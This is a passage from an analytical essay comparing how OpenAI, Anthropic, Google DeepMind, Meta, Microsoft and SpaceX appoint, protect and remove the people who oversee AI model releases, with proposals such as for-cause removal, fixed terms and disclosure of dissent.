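The appointment also helped OpenAI meet a deadline. It had promised Delaware that by late October 2026 at least two of the nonprofit's directors would not sit on the company's board, and until Christiano arrived Kolter was the only one. California's version of the promise refers to "at least one current NFP director" in addition to the chair, which, read strictly, could mean someone who was already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025. The deadline explains why OpenAI appointed someone, but a much less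 outspoken person than Christiano could also have met the Delaware requirement.

Christiano cannot stop a release alone. If the four members named in September 2024 are still serving, he is one of five, and he and Kolter would need to persuade one of the three who also sit on the company's board. One of those three, D'Angelo, voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. Asch's experiments suggest that a second independent member may make it easier for others to speak up.

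### Overlapping boards and part-time overseers

Not For Private Gain wants stronger oversight, so it has reason to look for faults. But most of its criticisms are factual claims that OpenAI could easily disprove if they were wrong.

Its first concern is that the same people run both boards. The nonprofit's directors are supposed to control the company's directors and can remove them, but nine of the ten would be supervising themselves. They must attend yearly training on how their duties to the two boards differ. Six of the ten also have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. On the committee, D'Angelo has such a tie because Quora's Poe is a major customer. David Vélez, who runs a digital bank, and Robin Vince, who runs a large American bank, joined both boards in July 2026. Both banks use OpenAI's products.

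Law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that when directors also sit on the commercial board, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants.

The nonprofit has a large financial interest in the company's growth. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, and it will receive more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards releasing models quickly. The agreement forbids members from considering shareholders' interests when they decide on safety, but nobody can easily check whether they comply.

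The committee's members all work part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence of staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in early 2026, and most of those it announced were to work on its charitable grants. At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, said the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

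Part-time members without staff depend on managers for their evidence, so they may be unable to tell when to refuse a release, even if they are willing to. But the California agreement requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the people and resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is needed, the nonprofit's board decides. So if the committee has no staff, the nonprofit has either not asked for them or not insisted. This may be because nearly all the nonprofit's directors also run the company.

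The committee's other source of information is OpenAI's own safety researchers, whom it was meant to meet regularly. In October 2026 three of them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to the committee and two other bodies after OpenAI dismissed them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking information to the press and say they tried to follow the company's rules on working with outside experts. They warn that their dismissal and the way the company handled it have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly.

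They have an interest in defending their conduct, and a company may dismiss people who mishandle confidential information. But if they are right about the fear, the committee could keep all its members and still lose its best evidence, because the people below it would be deterred from reporting what managers leave out.

### Whether the committee is a rubber stamp

If Kolter's testimony is accurate, the committee was not a rubber stamp when it asked for those two delays. It changed what the company did, and he was still its chair several months later. The testimony does not show whether the committee would refuse something that Altman badly wanted.

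Five facts would help to settle it:

- which two models the committee asked OpenAI to delay, for how long and at what cost to the company
- how its members voted on GPT-6 Astra, and whether any of them objected
- whether it had any part in the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra
- what managers told it about the failures that preceded the Hugging Face incident, and when
- who can remove its members, and on what grounds

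Even with these answers, it would be hard to tell whether the upheaval of 2023 weakened OpenAI's overseers. The directors who lost their seats had used their power to dismiss the chief executive, while the committee exists mainly to review models before launch and has a clearer right to stop a release than they had. The nonprofit's board can still choose who runs the company, but since Altman's return it is not known to have opposed him on anything as serious as his own job.

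OpenAI could publish much of the missing information in the annual reports on its mission that it promised the attorneys general. It had not published one by early September 2026, and the first was due around the end of October. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain when the committee had used its authority, what staff it had and how it learned of safety incidents. But the agreement requires the reports only to demonstrate progress towards the mission, so OpenAI could comply without mentioning the committee.

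The attorneys general are better placed to find out. They are entitled to regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders, and California must receive a copy of the contract that defines the committee's approval right. They could also intervene, in Not For Private Gain's reading, if the committee approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Committee members therefore have to consider how a regulator might judge an approval, as well as how their colleagues might react to a refusal.

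## Who can appoint and remove the overseers at other AI developers

OpenAI has not published the rules for removing members of its safety committee. Anthropic also kept the terms of its Long-Term Benefit Trust private for years. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, still called the trust opaque. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement with US regulators, along with a preliminary prospectus for the share sale it completed in November.

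### The seven seats on Anthropic's board

The trust elects and removes four of Anthropic's seven directors through a special share that carries no claim on profits. According to Anthropic's prospectus, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds another special share, with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. That is enough to elect the other three directors, however many shares the public buys. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that if a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use their share, its votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders.

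凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes an extra condition on one of the trust's four seats. The board's nominating committee can refuse to agree when the trust fills this designated seat or removes its director without alleging misconduct. If it refuses, Anthropic's employees vote on the matter.

The designated director's seat could decide who controls the board. Suppose the trustees believe the chief executive is hiding a serious danger and want the board to dismiss him. If the three directors elected by the founders support him, all four of the trust's directors must vote against him. The trust can replace three of its four directors whenever it likes. But if the fourth, the designated director, sides with the chief executive, the trust needs the nominating committee or the employees to agree before it can put someone else in the seat.

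*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. They can do so over this one seat if the nominating committee objects first, and losing that seat would be enough to end the trust's majority.

OpenAI's staff had no formal say in November 2023 and got their chief executive back by threatening to leave. A staff vote is more orderly and might make a walkout less likely. But many employees own shares, so a dispute over the body meant to restrain commercial pressure could be decided by people who gain when the company does well.

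A vacant board seat can matter as much as any of these rules. When Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined Anthropic's board in April 2026, the company announced that directors chosen by the trust now made up a majority. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by late October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three others. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force before the share sale.

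The trust's majority therefore lasted only a few weeks, then lapsed for at least five months. There is no sign that anyone forced Kreps out, and loops presumes he had a conflict of interest. The trust could have restored its majority by choosing a successor, so it is partly responsible for the delay.

### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees. Stokel-Walker reports that the founders helped select the first five. Since then, the existing trustees have chosen new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to Anthropic's announcement of a later appointment. Trustees serve one-year terms.

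A trustee who annoys the chief executive therefore needs the support of the other trustees, not of management, to stay on. This protects dissenters, but the short term weakens the protection, because a majority of the trustees can drop a difficult colleague within a year by not re-electing her. The published descriptions also don't explain how much influence the company has when the trustees consult it about candidates.

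Turnover has been high, and by October 2026 only Neil Buddy Shah remained of the first five. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, left in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts of interest. Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's safety committee, left in April 2024 for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute. None of the four who left is known to have lost a seat for dissenting.

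The most awkward departure was that of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, who left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Anthropic (2026) emphasises that trustees hold no shares and are independent of management. But a trustee can still hope for a senior job at the company, and so have a reason to avoid quarrels with the people who would offer it. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar held back for this reason. A rule against hiring trustees for some years after they leave would remove the doubt.

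Mowshowitz considers the trust a body for good governance, not AI safety. In late October its four members were Shah, who works in global health; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Their reputations and jobs don't depend on Anthropic, which should make it easier for them to refuse. But although the prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields of expertise, none of the four made a career in it, so they may find it harder to know when a refusal is warranted.

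### The charge that the trust is powerless

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post from 2024, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic had disclosed that a large enough majority of stockholders could alter the trust without the trustees' consent, but had not disclosed how large that majority had to be.

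*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) gives the company's case for this power. The trust was an experiment, and Anthropic wanted a "failsafe" in case it went wrong. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power to appoint more directors, because by then the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher.

That is a fair reason to have some means of correction, but nobody could judge it without knowing the threshold. 凤凰网 reports a threshold of 85% of the ordinary shareholders' votes, so holders of just over 15% could keep the trust in place. When a few investment firms held much of the stock, they might have assembled that majority with a few telephone calls. That is far harder at a listed company with many thousands of shareholders, some of whom never vote. Fortune (2026) describes a paper that rates Anthropic's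 structure above OpenAI's but points to the investors' power to end the trust. At this threshold, that power looks less threatening than it did in 2024.

The company's charter also protects the trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which analyses an earlier version of the charter, finds that Anthropic could not take away the trust's powers while its special share existed, and that only the trust could choose to convert the share. The trust can wind itself up if the board approves. Given these protections, a company that wanted a weaker trust would be more likely to succeed by seeking friendlier trustees than by holding a vote to abolish it.

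Outsiders have little power to make the trustees do their job. Sharma (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if, alone or as a group, they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the case. Kahn mentions reports that the share sale could value Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, so a tenth of the voting shares might cost well over $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can also enforce the agreement. A trustee planning to confront management therefore has to consider that management could sue, while no representative of the public has a similar right under the agreement. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, answers to two state attorneys general.

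The trust can replace three directors even if the founders object, and shareholders would struggle to abolish it. But it is not known to have removed a director or elected one whom management opposed, so it is unclear whether it would use this power in a dispute.

### Who has to approve a release at Anthropic

Anthropic says in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Its Frontier Red Team, a group of employees, tests each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to release, delay or restrict the model. The board's safety and risk committee helps oversee this work.

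Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether a model's risk assessment is adequate and whether the plan to develop or release the model can go ahead.

Sharma identifies one exception, in which the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. It applies when the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the danger that other companies' systems already pose. Requiring outside consent here is sensible, because a company in a race will often be tempted to argue that its rivals would build the same thing anyway. The word "heavily" is a weakness, however, because managers who expect a refusal could write a report that relies more on the model's safeguards and mentions competitors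 only in passing.

Outside that case, the trust can influence a release only indirectly, by changing the directors who supervise the chief executive. That takes time, and a model already in use may be hard to withdraw. According to loops, the charter requires Anthropic to warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release directly. Anthropic's trustees have less say over releases but are better protected from removal, because neither managers nor the founders can vote them out.

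### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX

The other large American developers rely on ordinary company boards and on committees of their own employees.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes, enough to elect or remove the entire board. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never published the members' names. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had sought a more independent legal structure for years, but that the talks had ended without one. Under DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a danger threshold can go on general release only after an "appropriate corporate governance" body, chosen by the company, finds its safety case adequate.

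At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chair, and holds about 60% of the votes. Under the company's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, a review team led by senior managers makes decisions about risky models. A Meta director who opposed a release that Zuckerberg wanted would depend on him for re-election, much like the directors in Warther's model.

Meta's Oversight Board is better protected, but it has no power over the release of AI models. It reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram, and those rulings bind the company. Under the board's charter, trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how the member decided a case. The board also publishes dissenting views. Meta has therefore shown that a technology company can accept such terms, though only for decisions about individual posts, where losing does it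 little harm.

Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, and investors elect its directors every year, so its directors have less to fear from a single person than Meta's do. But investors who want higher profits would have no obvious reason to reward a director for delaying a product. A board committee receives reports on responsible AI, and under the company's 2025 policy on its most capable models, executives make the release decisions.

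SpaceX absorbed Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026. Fan and Nguyen had grouped xAI with OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose unusual structures grew out of concern about AI safety. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC later reported. Musk has long held a large majority of SpaceX's votes, so he can choose the people who are supposed to supervise him.

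| Developer | Body that oversees model safety | Who controls its membership | Can it stop a release? | Does it publish dissent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees, after consulting the company | Only where its approval is mandatory; otherwise through the directors it elects | Yearly commentary, but no votes |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Presumably the nonprofit's board | Yes | No |
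| Google DeepMind | Internal councils, under Alphabet's board | Managers; Page and Brin for the board | The board could overrule managers | No |
| Meta | Internal review team, under Meta's board | Managers; Zuckerberg for the board | The board could overrule managers | No |
| Microsoft | Internal reviewers and a board committee | Managers; shareholders for the board | The board could overrule managers | No |
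| SpaceX's AI division | No separate body known | Musk, for SpaceX's board | The board could overrule managers | No |

Any board of directors can in principle forbid a release, so the table's fourth column makes oversight at the last four companies look stronger than it is. None of them has given that power to people whom its managers or controlling shareholders cannot replace. The entry for Anthropic refers to the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which ends with a commentary from the trust. Anthropic plans to publish the report every year, so the trustees have a regular place to object in public.

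### Advisory councils

A company can dissolve a council that only gives advice whenever it wants. In March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member declined to serve. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

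Google did not need a vote, a stated cause or anyone else's consent to end its council. The council had not opposed anything, so Google was not silencing critics, but it could have done the same to a council that had just advised against a product.

Axon's ethics board had more success at first. In 2019 it advised the company not to put face recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 a majority of the board advised against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced Taser drones for schools anyway. The company paused the project within a week, as most of the board was resigning.

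The resignations achieved what the advice had not, although the public outcry must have helped. But members can resign only once, and the company can then choose their successors. OpenAI's advisers on wellbeing have not had to decide whether to resign, since the company shelved the erotic mode they opposed.

### What protective rules would prevent

A rule that allows removal only for a stated cause, such as misconduct, would have protected the members of the US vaccine committee whom Kennedy dismissed. It also lets a removed member contest the cause in court. But a determined company can look for a cause. Altman's complaint about D'Angelo in April 2023 concerned a conflict of interest, which most such rules would accept as cause if it were serious enough. The rule also doesn't protect a member whose term is about to end.

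Fixed terms free overseers from the need to please management only if the terms are long and members cannot serve twice. A single six-year term, for example, would remove the pressure that seems to deter first-term directors in China from dissenting. It would not stop a company or government from waiting for critics to leave, which is how the Polish government gained control of the Constitutional Tribunal. Staggered terms slow this because only a few seats fall vacant at a time. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, serve one-year terms that their fellow trustees can renew.

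Having outsiders appoint overseers takes the choice away from the people under review and guards against the gradual replacement that Hermalin and Weisbach describe. But much depends on who the outsider is. Kennedy did not work for the companies whose vaccines his committee reviewed, yet he picked members who shared his aims. A body that chooses its own successors, like Anthropic's trust, avoids dependence on one official, but its members may still increasingly choose people much like themselves. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called relying on five individuals "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

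A supermajority rule makes removal harder but not impossible. On a board of seven, a two-thirds rule requires five votes to remove a member, so a dissenter can keep her seat with two allies but not with one. The rule helps a lone critic least, and in Asch's experiments the lone critic was under the most pressure. It protects incompetent members just as well, which is why Anthropic kept a way for shareholders to end the trust. No voting threshold would have kept OpenAI's directors in their seats in 2023, because nobody voted them out.

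A duty to publish votes and reasons makes a dissenter harder to ignore, as it did on Chinese boards. The same duty at an AI developer would let outsiders see whether its overseers ever object and what happens to those who do. Companies would object, with some justification, that a published account of a model's dangerous abilities could help attackers. They could address most of that concern by publishing the vote immediately and the technical reasons later. Publication may also lead members to keep their frank objections private and put a milder version on the record.

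These rules protect members' seats but don't ensure that the company can afford to delay a launch. Sharma proposes that the chief financial officer calculate what a 90-day delay would cost, including computing bills and obligations to customers, before a board approves any launch. If the delay would cause a financial crisis, the overseers will hesitate to order it even when their positions are secure. Sharma also wants anyone who overrides a pause to be named, with the reasons recorded before the release, so that managers can't go ahead first and explain later.

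### When a director leaves over a disagreement

US securities law already requires listed companies to disclose some directors' dissent publicly. Companies report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. Item 5.02(a) applies when a director resigns or refuses to stand again because of a disagreement with the company over its operations, policies or practices, if an executive officer knows of the disagreement. It also applies when the company removes a director for cause.

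The company must describe the circumstances and file any letter the director has written about them. It must also show the director its account, let her reply in writing, and publish the reply. A director who resigned over an unsafe release could therefore make her reasons known to investors.

But the rule reveals much less about directors who are eased out or leave quietly than about those who leave in open protest. If the company removes a director without giving a cause, it has to disclose only the fact and the date. If it declines to nominate her again, Item 5.02(a) does not apply, because she has neither resigned nor refused to stand. A director who would rather leave quietly can cite other commitments.

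The rule also covers only directors of the listed company itself, not Anthropic's trustees, DeepMind's internal councils or outside advisers. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft must comply, and so must Anthropic now that the public can buy its shares. Anthropic was still private when Kreps left its board in May 2026, so it did not have to explain the departure publicly.

If OpenAI sells shares to the public, the rule will cover the members of its safety committee who also sit on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano are on the committee but not the board, so if either resigned because the company had ignored the committee, this rule would not require OpenAI to say so.
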